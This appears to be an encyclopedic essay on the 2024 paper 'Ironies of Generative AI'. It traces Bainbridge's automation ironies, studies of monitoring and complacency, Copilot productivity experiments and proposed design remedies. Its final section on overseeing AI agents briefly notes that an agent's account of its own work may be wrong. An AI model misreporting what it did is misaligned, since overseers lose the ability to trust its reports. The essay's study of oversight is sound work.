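# "Ironies of Generative AI": the Microsoft Research paper on productivity loss and human oversight

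## The 1983 argument about automation that the paper revives

*Ironies of Generative AI* offers an explanation for why people who work with generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images on request) sometimes get less done than they would without it. Auste Simkute, Lev Tankelevitch, Viktor Kewenig, Ava Elizabeth Scott, Abigail Sellen and Sean Rintel, who came from Microsoft Research, the University of Edinburgh and University College London, released it as a preprint in February 2024. The *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction* published it that October, in volume 41, issue 5.

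*Ironies of Generative AI* traces the productivity loss to four causes: people move from producing work to evaluating it, and the tools rearrange their workflow, interrupt them, and make easy tasks easier but hard tasks harder. According to the paper, researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines and how to design machines for them, found the same problems decades ago in cockpits and control rooms. The 2024 paper's title borrows from the best-known account of those problems, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page article in the engineering journal *Automatica*.

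Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". An irony of automation occurs when automating a task produces the opposite of what the designers intended, such as more work for the person they meant to relieve. She based her 1983 article on other people's studies and some acquaintance with real plants, without running an experiment of her own. Some steps of her argument are better supported than others.

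### What the designer leaves behind

The designer of a control system may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate the operator from the system. Bainbridge saw two problems with this. First, designers also make errors, and these can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. She had no figures on this because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. Second, the operator is still left with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These form an arbitrary collection, and the operator often has little help in doing them.

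Automation nearly always leaves people with two jobs. They monitor the system to see that it works, and when it doesn't, they take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. Bainbridge's example is a step change, in which an operator moves the output of a process from one level to another. An experienced operator does this smoothly, with the fewest possible actions. A novice overshoots, corrects, and sets the output swinging around the target. The difference is in knowing when to act and how much to adjust. That skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a novice again on the day it fails. By then something has gone wrong with the process, the usual actions may not work, and the operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy handling.

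Knowledge also fades without use. To deal with an unfamiliar fault, an operator has to devise a strategy from an understanding of how the plant behaves, and people retrieve such understanding efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject in which her readers once passed an examination and which they haven't thought about since. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, because operators develop this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on monitoring by former manual operators, whose skills later operators would have no chance to acquire.

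The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Someone running a process by hand gradually builds up predictions and decisions about what it will do next. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in quickly after the process has run automatically for hours acts on very little information.

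Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible. Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the operator's watch, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She states the half-hour limit more firmly than the wider literature does. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, reviewed the radar and sonar studies and noted that attention usually slipped only after a considerable time, such as two hours, though some researchers had seen it happen sooner.

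A deeper problem makes monitoring what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", even for an operator who never tires. Engineers installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to check that it is doing the job well. If a computer decides faster, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria than a person can, nobody can follow its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, but engineers gave these decisions to a computer because human judgement wasn't adequate to make them.

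The job is also unpleasant because it is both boring and very responsible. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Her remedies included regular spells of manual control and practice on simulators. They led her to what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need people to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

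### When checking adds to the load

Most of this concerns safety and control, and little of it concerns productivity. Bainbridge does mention one study closer to the 2024 paper's subject. In 1980 Ephrath reported that a system performed worse when its operator had a computer's help, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload. This is a small-scale version of the 2024 paper's thesis, but Bainbridge provides little evidence for it. She gives the study one sentence and no numbers, and cites a talk at a NATO symposium in Roskilde, Denmark.

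A page later she reports Ephrath and Young's 1981 finding that people did better by hand when managing a single control loop, but better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. She took this to suggest that computer aid works best when workload is high. The two findings are consistent if checking the machine is worthwhile only where it substantially reduces the person's workload. On that reading, Ephrath's operators had too little to gain from the computer's help.

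The fourth cause in the 2024 paper comes from a remark in the same article that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult. Bainbridge cites no study for this there, but it follows from her earlier argument, because operators practised and kept up with the state of the plant by doing the easy parts. Her own examples include an exception. Johannsen and Rouse found in 1981 that pilots on autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself was in an emergency, possibly because the autopilot left them free to think.

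### Situational awareness and complacency

The operator's running picture of the plant is now called situational awareness, which means perceiving what is going on in a task, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Simkute and colleagues take the term from the engineer Mica Endsley and treat the loss of this awareness as a key reason why evaluating AI output is so demanding.

Willems and Truitt tested how air traffic controllers' awareness changes when they monitor traffic instead of directing it. Working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), they recruited 16 fully qualified controllers from 12 centres, trained them on an invented sector of airspace, and gave each of them four half-hour scenarios. In two scenarios the controllers directed traffic as usual, and in the other two they watched while the aircraft kept clear of one another without help. Each pair included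 a busy scenario, with a new aircraft about every minute, and a quieter one, with one about every two minutes. Every five minutes or so, an experimenter phoned the controller with a question, such as which of two aircraft was flying higher. The researchers treated a slow answer as a sign of poor awareness.

The controllers answered more slowly when they were only monitoring. Heavier traffic sharply reduced their awareness when they were monitoring, but not when they were in control. In questionnaires afterwards, they reported no difference in awareness between the two roles, and people who don't know they have lost track have little reason to look harder. They also rated their workload lower as monitors. This is somewhat at odds with Simkute and colleagues, who stress that monitoring can impose a considerable workload of its own, perhaps because a controller watching aircraft separate themselves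 has nothing to approve or correct, whereas someone reviewing generated code does.

Simkute and colleagues (2024) cite another FAA experiment, *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Endsley, Mogford and colleagues, 1997), as a case of passive processing. "Free flight" was a plan to let pilots choose and change their own routes. Ten controllers from the Jacksonville centre worked 80 simulated runs under four sets of rules, ranging from the ordinary ones to a set that let pilots change course without telling anyone. At four random moments in each run, the experimenters froze the simulation, blanked the radar screen and asked the controller to mark every aircraft on an empty map. Under the freer rules, the controllers knew of fewer aircraft and understood less about what those aircraft would do next. Seven of the 13 operational errors,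 lapses in keeping aircraft safely apart, occurred under the freest rules, though with so few errors the pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The experiment is weak evidence about automation, because the experimenters made the pilots less predictable without adding automation or changing the controllers' equipment.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high rate, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes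 for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine alternated.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Having other things to do seems to have hurt their performance. This differs from the 1983 picture of a bored watchman and is closer to office work, where people check a machine's output in between their other tasks. The finding is also more encouraging about oversight, at least over half-hour stretches. Studies don't always find complacency, either. In a 1989 study listed in the FAA's *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, Thackray and Touchstone expected people to grow less alert and less efficient at detecting aircraft conflicts when a computer helped them, but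 their results did not support the prediction.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a tool that detected conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment the tool was reliable, and the controllers performed better with less mental workload. In the second it was inaccurate, and the controllers detected a particular conflict better without it. Simkute and colleagues use the second result to show that people monitor unreliable automation badly, but they describe it as better detection of conflicts in general, which is broader than the claim in the original abstract. The first result matters at least as much for an argument about productivity, because it shows that a sufficiently good aid helped.

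### From control rooms to AI

Bainbridge published her article four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators from such systems. Barry Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, counts it among the works that explained why this would make matters worse in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017). He found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited it by November 2016, compared with 564 for a 1980 paper on flight-deck automation by Wiener and Curry that had raised several of the same concerns. He argued that decades of research and accident investigation had not resolved the problems, and he mentions an aviation accident in which a lack of occasional manual flying played a part. Engineers were by then developing self-driving road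 vehicles, and he thought the old concerns applied fully to them.

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, applies the argument to AI. She restates the older findings as an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She adds five ironies specific to AI. The first is that AI is still not very intelligent. The other four get worse as AI improves. More intelligent and adaptive AI is harder to understand, partly because it keeps changing. More capable AI weakens the habits people use to compensate for a system's shortcomings. It is also more opaque, so people struggle to find its limits and biases and to tell when to use it. The more naturally AI communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.

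The first of these was a judgment of the ChatGPT of early 2023, which Endsley described as rephrasing information from a database, and it doesn't hold for later models. The other four don't depend on it, and the third has the best support of them. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were, much as the air traffic controllers had shown. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed the autopilot improved their situational awareness, while 45% reported increased complacency. But the conundrum describes the overseer, and is little evidence of how well the person and machine perform together. A more reliable machine also leaves fewer errors to catch, so people and machines together may not do worse even if Endsley is right about human attention.

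In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, a 2024 interview, Endsley says that a bad film recommendation does little harm and that the problems start in high-risk industrial settings. Most office uses of generative AI carry a risk somewhere between these two.

Simkute and colleagues acknowledge the parallel with Endsley in a footnote. They explain that she takes a high-level view of all kinds of AI, whereas they cover only generative AI and concrete difficulties documented in studies of its users. Most of those users are programmers, who can usually stop and read, while a plant operator has to deal with a process going out of control. Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Mistakes in generated code are also far more common than the rare abnormalities her operators watched for. Bainbridge's points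 about vigilance and emergencies therefore apply poorly to programmers. Her points about losing the mental picture of the work and the extra labour of checking apply best, though her own evidence for theDIY labour of checking was Ephrath's talk.

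## The paper's diagnosis: four ways generative AI can cost its users time

Simkute and colleagues had much more evidence about the work of checking than Bainbridge did. By the end of 2023, researchers had watched programmers, writers, designers and consultants work with generative AI, and the 2024 paper compares their findings with older research on automation. It is a synthesis, with no new data. Simkute and colleagues don't explain how they searched for and chose studies, and they don't combine the results into an overall estimate. The paper can therefore show how people lose time with these tools, but not how often or how much. Coupé and Wu (2025) later combined the available studies in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* and estimated that generative AI raised productivity by 17% on average, though results varied widely between studies.

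Most of the 2024 paper's AI evidence concerns coding assistants, which suggest code while a programmer writes. The main one was GitHub Copilot, released in June 2021 and run on Codex, an OpenAI model. *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) cites figures showing that Codex wrote fully correct code for 29% of unfamiliar programming tasks at the first attempt. Later models are far more accurate, so the studies are now a historical record of how people coped with a tool that was often wrong, in roughly its first two years.

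### From producing to checking

Generative AI changes the user's role from producing work to evaluating it, which Simkute and colleagues call the production-to-evaluation shift. A programmer who accepts a function from Copilot has to read it to learn what each line is for, which they would already know if they had written it. The paper compares this shift to the experience of pilots, who reported that trying to understand cockpit automation took their attention away from flying. A 2024 survey of research on AI for code, *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models*, describes a study in which programmers spent 34.3% of their session double-checking and editing Copilot's suggestions.

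The paper's main evidence that checking can cancel out the gain comes from an experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues with 24 participants, all but one university students. Each did one Python task with Copilot and another with Intellisense, a popular code editor's ordinary autocomplete, which suggests one word or symbol at a time. The three possible tasks were editing a data file, extracting the links from a web page and plotting a graph. Participants had 20 minutes for each task and could search the internet.

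Five participants failed their task with Copilot, and two failed with Intellisense. Those who finished took 9 minutes 18 seconds on average with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds without it. Simkute and colleagues report that the Copilot users failed more often and were no faster when they succeeded. They leave out that the difference in failures was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. An experiment this small could only have detected a large effect, and it doesn't show whether people lost time by using Copilot.

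Three of the five failures began with incorrect code from Copilot. In one, Copilot suggested extracting the links with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, which is very hard to get right for web pages. The participant saw that it was wrong, kept trying to fix it, and ran out of time without considering a simpler method. Half of the 24 participants said Copilot's code was hard to understand and change, and one explained that they had no initial intuition about where the bugs might be because they hadn't written it. Even so, 19 of the 24 preferred Copilot to Intellisense, so whether people like a tool is a poor guide to whether it saves them time.

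Simkute and colleagues interpret the trouble with debugging as a loss of situational awareness, and argue that several features of generative AI make this loss worse. It produces long outputs, often several at once, faster than users can read them properly. It is opaque, so users can't tell which parts of their code or comments a suggestion is based on. It is also unreliable. The same prompt can produce different results, and the errors in a long output may be subtle. Overloaded users may become complacent. The errors they miss create more work later, which leaves them even less attention for checking.

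Complacency makes work less accurate before it makes it slower. In the largest experiment the paper cites on this point, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) tested 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They gave 373 of them a business problem, with figures and interviews to analyse, chosen to be beyond the abilities of GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84% got the right answer, compared with 71% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short introduction to prompting. The consultants without AI took about 38 minutes, those with GPT-4 alone about 31, and those with the introduction about 26. The answers written with AI also scored higher for coherence, which would make the mistakes harder for a manager to notice. Someone might have had to redo the work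 later, but the experiment didn't measure that.

### New tasks and lost cues

Automation can also change the steps, order and feedback of a person's work, which the paper calls workflow restructuring. With generative AI, users have to write prompts and adapt what comes back. Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) saw programmers do both in *Grounded Copilot*, a study of 20 people, 15 of them from academia, who used Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes on tasks in four programming languages. The study had no comparison group because its purpose was to describe how people work with the tool, not to measure its effect. Participants wrote detailed comments to tell Copilot what they wanted, reworded them when the suggestions were poor, and then deleted them because they were no use to human readers.

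Adapting Copilot's code could save typing, and several participants liked having something to edit. But one participant accepted code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. They never found the error, spent a long time adding code to fix an unrelated problem, and didn't finish.

The paper compares this extra work to an older example from medicine, in which physicians learned to manipulate monitors showing patients' physiological data to suit the way they worked. This was an additional task, so they avoided it when they were busy. The preprint appears to cite the wrong source for this example, a 1998 article by Cork, Detmer and Friedman about a questionnaire on physicians' use of computers and attitudes towards them. The intended source appears to be Cook and Woods's *Adapting to New Technology in the Operating Room*, which Simkute and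 colleagues cite elsewhere.

People may also lose their place in a familiar sequence of steps. Some of the programmers Barke and colleagues observed normally plan a program's overall structure before filling in the details, but long suggestions drew them into the details first. Beginners have less of a plan to return to. *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 19 students who were at the end of an introductory programming course and had never used Copilot. Each had 30 minutes to write a program based on the game Minesweeper.

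Prather and colleagues identified two habits among students using Copilot. In "shepherding", students spent most of their time trying to get Copilot to produce the code they thought they needed. In "drifting", they accepted a suggestion, adapted it, deleted it and began again with another. At least once, 13 of the 19 students deleted code they had just accepted. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the students would have finished sooner without this apparently wasted effort, working on their own. When asked about Copilot's advantages, 15 of the 19 mentioned speed.

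The last change is a loss of feedback. When paper mills automated, their operators moved into control rooms, away from the smells and sounds they had used to judge how the process was going. Simkute and colleagues see something similar when programmers use Copilot instead of searching Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where programmers compare, correct and explain solutions. Copilot's code comes without that discussion. Vaithilingam and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why Copilot saved so little time in their experiment. Code from the web takes longer to find, but it generally works and comes with an explanation.

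### Interruptions

Early Copilot offered suggestions whenever the programmer paused, whether or not they wanted one. Psychologists had already found that long and complex interruptions make it harder to resume a task. In the coding studies, the same suggestion could be a nuisance or a help, depending on what the programmer was doing when it appeared.

Barke and colleagues distinguish two modes of working. In "acceleration", the programmer already knows what to write and uses Copilot to write it faster. They scan a suggestion for something they expected, such as a function name or a loop, and accept or reject it almost at once. Suggestions that complete the current line suit this mode. With a longer one, the programmer has to stop, read code they didn't ask for, decide whether it is better than what they had in mind, and then recall their original plan. One participant rejected a 16-line suggestion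 after four seconds, but others felt compelled to read whatever appeared. Three participants had turned Copilot off before the study, partly because it distracted them.

In "exploration", the programmer doesn't know how to proceed, so a long suggestion can't make them lose track of a half-written line. It may show them how to structure the code or which functions to use. They have often asked for it, and they expect to spend time reading and testing it. One participant accepted a 40-line block because it was close enough to modify. Exploration also had drawbacks. Five participants disliked the separate panel that displayed up to ten alternatives, which added to their mental load. Across the study, participants interacted with Copilot for 249 minutes in exploration and 105 in acceleration, so they spent less than a third of that time in the mode where long suggestions do the most harm.

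Of the four causes, interruption depends most on the design of the tool. A tool that suggests code only when asked doesn't interrupt users while they type, even if the code is bad.

### Easy tasks easier, hard tasks harder

Simkute and colleagues call the fourth cause task-complexity polarization, which earlier researchers called "clumsy automation". Automation can make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. For example, an autopilot relieves pilots in straight flight, when they have little to do, but they may have to reprogram it during landing, when they are already busy.

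The evidence that AI made easy programming easier is fairly good. Barke and colleagues found that programmers could work faster with Copilot once they had divided a problem into small pieces they understood well. Dividing the problem was often the difficult part, and Copilot did little to help with it. The evidence that AI made hard tasks harder is weaker. For this claim, the paper relies largely on its other three causes, and adds that long suggestions, which could help most with complex work, are also the most likely to contain errors.

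The experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues gives slight support for polarization. It included an easy, a medium and a hard task, and eight people attempted each task with Copilot and eight without it. Everyone completed the easy task. Two people failed the medium task with Copilot and none without it, and three failed the hard task with Copilot and two without it. Copilot users were faster on the hard task, averaging about 11 minutes against 13 and a half, but these averages exclude the people who failed.

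The consultants' results suggest that a task's difficulty is a poor guide to whether AI will help with it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave the other 385 consultants 18 demanding product-development tasks that GPT-4 could handle. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The researchers describe the limit of AI's abilities as a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally difficult to people can fall on either side of it. For the user, the important factors are how often the AI fails at a task and how much effort it takes to find and fix the failure.

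### When the costs exceed the savings

The paper contains no calculation of when these costs outweigh the benefit. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from the paper. With AI, the expected time for a task is:

prompting + review + (chance of failure × repair)

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand. With AI, prompting takes 3 minutes, review takes 10, and repairing a bad result takes 40. If the AI fails 30% of the time, the expected total is 3 + 10 + (0.3 × 40) = 25 minutes, so using it saves 5 minutes on average. If it fails half the time, the expected total is 33 minutes, so using it loses 3. The two methods take the same expected time at a failure rate of 42.5%.

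If a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and prompting, review and repair also take twice as long, the break-even point stays at 42.5%. A harder task can still take longer with AI than by hand if the AI fails at it more often, or if review time grows faster than the task itself, as in the right-hand column, where review takes three times as long.

| | Simple task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 30 min | 60 min |
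| Prompting | 3 min | 6 min |
| Review | 10 min | 30 min |
| Repair after a failure | 40 min | 80 min |
| Expected time at 30% failure | 25 min | 60 min |
| Expected time at 50% failure | 33 min | 76 min |
| Break-even failure rate | 42.5% | 30% |

In both columns, repairing a failure takes longer than doing the whole task by hand. A user who knew this would discard the bad output and start over manually. For the simple task, that would cut the expected time at 50% failure to 28 minutes, a small saving instead of a loss. Part of the loss comes from misjudging how long a repair will take, the mistake Vaithilingam and colleagues saw in the participants who got stuck.

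The argument also depends on how often the models of the time failed. If Codex got 29% of unfamiliar tasks right at the first attempt, it failed at 71% of them, far above the break-even point in either column. Prather and colleagues put its accuracy at about 70% to 80% on exercises from programming courses, and at that rate it would save time on the simple task. The formula assumes that review catches every failure, which the consultants' results contradict, and it ignores the time people lose to suggestions they reject.

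### Does more checking mean less productivity?

Simkute and colleagues cite Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as evidence that editing AI text has replaced most of the time spent on "creative writing", though the tasks were press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails. Noy and Zhang gave these tasks to 453 professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and experienced professionals who didn't know who had used ChatGPT rated their work 18% higher. So people can save a great deal of time even when they switch from producing text to evaluating it.

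The ChatGPT group saved time partly by evaluating very little. A third of them said they had submitted its first output unedited. Those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and those who edited longer didn't get higher grades. Review took almost no time and failures were rare, but the tasks didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, so there was little to check. Noy told MIT News that the gains would be smaller in real work, where people need time to check facts and write prompts. The experiment shows that a shift to evaluation doesn't have to reduce productivity, but it provides little evidence about work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

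Simkute and colleagues acknowledge large gains in programming, writing, law and consulting, and conclude only that the benefits "may not be guaranteed, evenly distributed, or fully exploited". The evidence supports that conclusion, but so would almost any mixture of gains and losses. Their account of who loses is less certain. They often single out novices, but *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?* (2024) found that assistants generally reduced completion times but might increase them for experienced participants.

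Skill decay, which was central to Bainbridge's argument, is not among the four causes. The coding studies probably could not have detected it, since their sessions lasted only about an hour. Some of the students Prather and colleagues interviewed did worry about it, and one expected that relying on Copilot would make them worse at solving problems. The effect of skill decay on productivity isn't obvious. A programmer whose skills had faded would take longer to review and repair the AI's work, but also longer to do the task by hand, so using AI could take them more time than before and still be faster than working without it.

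## The remedies the paper proposes, and whether they keep people able to oversee AI

Simkute and colleagues propose five remedies, all changes to the tool's design. They take these mainly from human factors research on aircraft, cars and hospitals, and add suggestions from the Copilot studies. They extrapolate from that work to generative AI, and didn't build or test any of the designs.

### Five changes to the tool

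"Ironies of Generative AI" proposes continuous feedback to address the shift from production to evaluation. The tool should supply some of what a programmer would have learned by writing the code. For example, Copilot could show which code and comments it had drawn on, mark the parts of a suggestion in which the model had less confidence, or generate test cases to show how the code handles unusual inputs. Vaithilingam and colleagues suggested the last two ideas for future tools. The supporting evidence is older research in which operators needed feedback to know when to step in.

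Marking confidence helps only if the model tends to be less confident where it is wrong. Otherwise users may check an unmarked error less carefully than they would with no marking. Generated tests have a similar weakness, because a model that has misunderstood the request may write tests that its wrong code passes.

The paper proposes personalization to address workflow restructuring. Users could turn off automatic suggestions and ask for help when they want it, tell the tool whether they want to speed up their work or explore options, or hide parts of their code from it. Here the evidence does involve generative AI, in a study of advertising copywriters. Experts and non-experts both wrote worse copy when AI produced most of the text than when it only commented on theirs. But the study compared two kinds of help, so it only weakly supports letting people choose.

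The third remedy, ecological interface design, also targets workflow restructuring. It means designing a display that directly shows the constraints and relationships of the work. A programmer might see an outline of the program at the top, working code beneath it, and the other parts of the program that a suggestion would affect. Simkute and colleagues cite studies in aviation, medicine and assisted driving in which such displays reduced workload and improved performance. But an aircraft's constraints stay much the same from flight to flight, while a general assistant may go from a tax letter to a database query within a minute. Its designers would have to work out what to show for each task.

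Simkute and colleagues propose handling interruptions through task stabilization, which means helping people keep their place in a main task before an interruption so that they can resume it. A coding tool could alert the programmer just before a long suggestion, or bookmark where they stopped. It could also complete only the current line while the programmer is absorbed in the work, and save longer suggestions for breaks between subtasks. There is fairly good evidence from outside AI that people respond faster to interruptions that come between parts of a task.

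The preprint cites "Andrews et al." as evidence that alerts help, but the entry in its reference list is a 2003 book review by Alex Andrew. The intended study is probably *The Effect of Alert Type to an Interruption on Primary Task Resumption*, by Andrews, Ratwani and Trafton. The study was based on a theory that a warning gives people time to link their unfinished goal to something in front of them, which then helps them return to the task. The theory may not apply well to Copilot, because programmers sometimes reject a long suggestion within seconds, and an alert before something so brief would be a second interruption.

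To counter task-complexity polarization, the paper proposes clear task allocation, in which users decide in advance which parts of the work the AI does. They might have it write the repetitive code, but on the difficult parts only help with planning or ask probing questions. Simkute and colleagues cite a cockpit simulator study in which pilots performed better when they didn't have to deal with the automation during their busiest tasks.

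### Bainbridge's doubts

Bainbridge considered versions of several of these ideas in 1983. One was a computer that would detect which kind of skill an operator was using and change the display to suit, but she said nobody knew how confusing people would find display changes they didn't control. Simkute and colleagues similarly suggest that a tool could detect whether a programmer is accelerating or exploring. If the tool was wrong, it would interrupt the programmer's thinking with a long block of code.

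She worried mainly about people under time pressure. She accepted that others could ask for a different display, and she liked the idea of operators designing their own. Programmers usually have the time, so her doubt applies less to personalization they control than to automatic detection.

She also wondered whether a display could be too easy to take in. Memory research suggested that people remember information better the more they have had to think about its meaning, so an operator who took everything in without effort might learn little about the plant and be less ready for an abnormal situation. If her speculation is right, it counts against ecological displays. It also counts against another of the 2024 proposals, highlighting keywords so that programmers can see at a glance whether a suggestion fits, because this saves them the reading that would have helped them understand the code.

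On task allocation, Bainbridge agreed that people must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. But she also quoted Sinaiko's 1972 observation that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it far more often when loads were heavy. Simkute and colleagues describe users of generative AI in similar words, though the only study they cite there is Prather and colleagues' study of students. If people take work back from the computer whenever they get busy, they won't keep to an allocation they made when they had less to do.

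Bainbridge thought it was no longer enough to give people and machines the tasks each does best, an approach known as the "Fitts list" after the psychologist Paul Fitts. This approach doesn't account for how the two work together, or how the person will stay skilled and motivated. Simkute and colleagues also want to divide work by each side's strengths and weaknesses, but they let the user choose and revise the division. With generative AI, the user would have to revise it often, since a task that one model fails at may be easy for the next.

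### Designing for an imagined worker

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, the safety researchers Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to the whole tradition that these remedies come from, though they don't discuss "Ironies of Generative AI" itself. They argue that the field of human factors has treated people as unreliable machine parts ever since Fitts, and has tried to control their variability through training, procedures, design and automation. But designers work from an idea of how people do a job, which always differs from how people actually do it. Workers improvise to cover the difference, so designers who try to remove that variability remove what makes their designs work.

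Hollnagel and Dekker's main example of this is Cook and Woods's operating-room study, which Simkute and colleagues also use. Anaesthetic teams had a new monitor that didn't suit them, so before each operation they went through an elaborate routine to set up a usable screen, which they came to call the "normal" screen. Simkute and colleagues treat this tailoring as extra work that automation creates, while Hollnagel and Dekker see it as people rescuing a poor design.

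A defender of the 2024 paper could answer that its remedies are mostly meant to give users more room to adapt. Personalization would let the anaesthetists save their screen. The paper also draws on studies that watched programmers at work, which is close to Hollnagel and Dekker's advice to ask people why they work as they do and what is "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do". The objection is harder to answer where the tool decides what state the user is in. Sorting programmers into two modes assumes the kind of imagined worker Hollnagel and Dekker criticize, and people who don't fit will have to work around the tool. However, Hollnagel and Dekker don't test their own approach against better displays, and it wouldn't tell a designer what to put on the screen.

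### Helping people reach their own answer

All five remedies still let the AI produce a finished answer for the user to check. Zhang and Reicherts question that arrangement in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025). They reviewed their own research on AI that helps people make decisions and found that people relied too heavily on complete recommendations. This overreliance grew with repeated use, even in short sessions spread over a longer period. It was also worse for difficult decisions, because a recommendation does little to help people understand a problem they were already unsure about.

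They favour "process-oriented support", in which the AI helps with the hardest parts of a task while the user works towards an answer. They compared this with AI recommendations in a study of how airline pilots choose where to divert a flight. One system recommended an airport, while the other kept an up-to-date table of relevant information and highlighted possible problems at each nearby airport. Pilots accepted the table more readily, over-relied on the AI less, and took about as long to decide. They decided faster only when they had both the table and a recommendation, apparently because they already understood the situation and didn't need a separate review.

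This study comes closest to testing continuous feedback and ecological design together, and the result is encouraging. But the AI wasn't generative, and Zhang and Reicherts give no figures for the result in their review.

A second comparison did use generative AI. Participants chose investment funds to match an investor's profile. *RecommendAI* gave them a list of funds with short explanations, while *ExtendAI* asked for their own plan and reasons first, then added comments. People using ExtendAI made fewer trades and had slightly better diversified portfolios. They also seemed to feel more responsible for their decisions. But RecommendAI gave participants more new ideas, and they were evenly split on which tool they preferred.

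The timing of help also involved a trade-off. An early recommendation could anchor people to the AI's view, while comments on a finished plan could come too late to change it. Zhang and Reicherts think the best time to help is while the user is still weighing up a rough idea. The 2024 paper instead advises waiting for a break between subtasks, which protects concentration but may deliver help after the user has made up their mind.

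Two of the 2024 paper's authors, Tankelevitch and Rintel, have pursued the concern through workshops at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Tankelevitch led the proposal for the first, *Tools for Thought* (Tankelevitch, Glassman and colleagues, 2025), held in Yokohama in 2025. He and Rintel both helped organise the second, held in Barcelona in April 2026. Process-oriented support was a common theme at the first workshop. In their proposal for the second, also called *Tools for Thought*, Zhang, von Felten and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that most of the designs from the first were specific to one setting and hard to transfer. They also expected resistance, since people who adopt AI to work faster may not welcome a tool that makes them think harder.

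### Overseeing agents

The 2024 remedies suit a person who looks at each suggestion as it arrives. An AI agent carries out a many-step task by itself and returns the result, so its user sees either the finished work or a long record of how the agent produced it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper without new data, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies build agents makes them harder to oversee.

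People using an agent have to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe. Many agents stop to ask for permission, and people who see many of these requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The agent's reasoning, plans and tool choices arrive faster than anyone can review them, and its account of what it did may be wrong, so more feedback doesn't guarantee a clearer view of what the agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and stopped checking code once it passed its tests because they assumed it was correct.

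Bainbridge proposed a remedy for this that isn't among the five. If a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, she wrote, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even when that is less efficient. But slowing an agent to reading speed would defeat much of the purpose of having one. Mitchell and colleagues mostly try to reduce the demands on the overseer's attention instead. They would set limits on what an agent may do without approval, leave routine checks to software, and have people review related changes together. These proposals resemble clear task allocation and well-timed interruptions, applied to larger pieces of work.

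Some of the other proposed supports make approval deliberately harder. A user might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change their mind. Employers would also have to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, and avoid output targets that penalize careful review.

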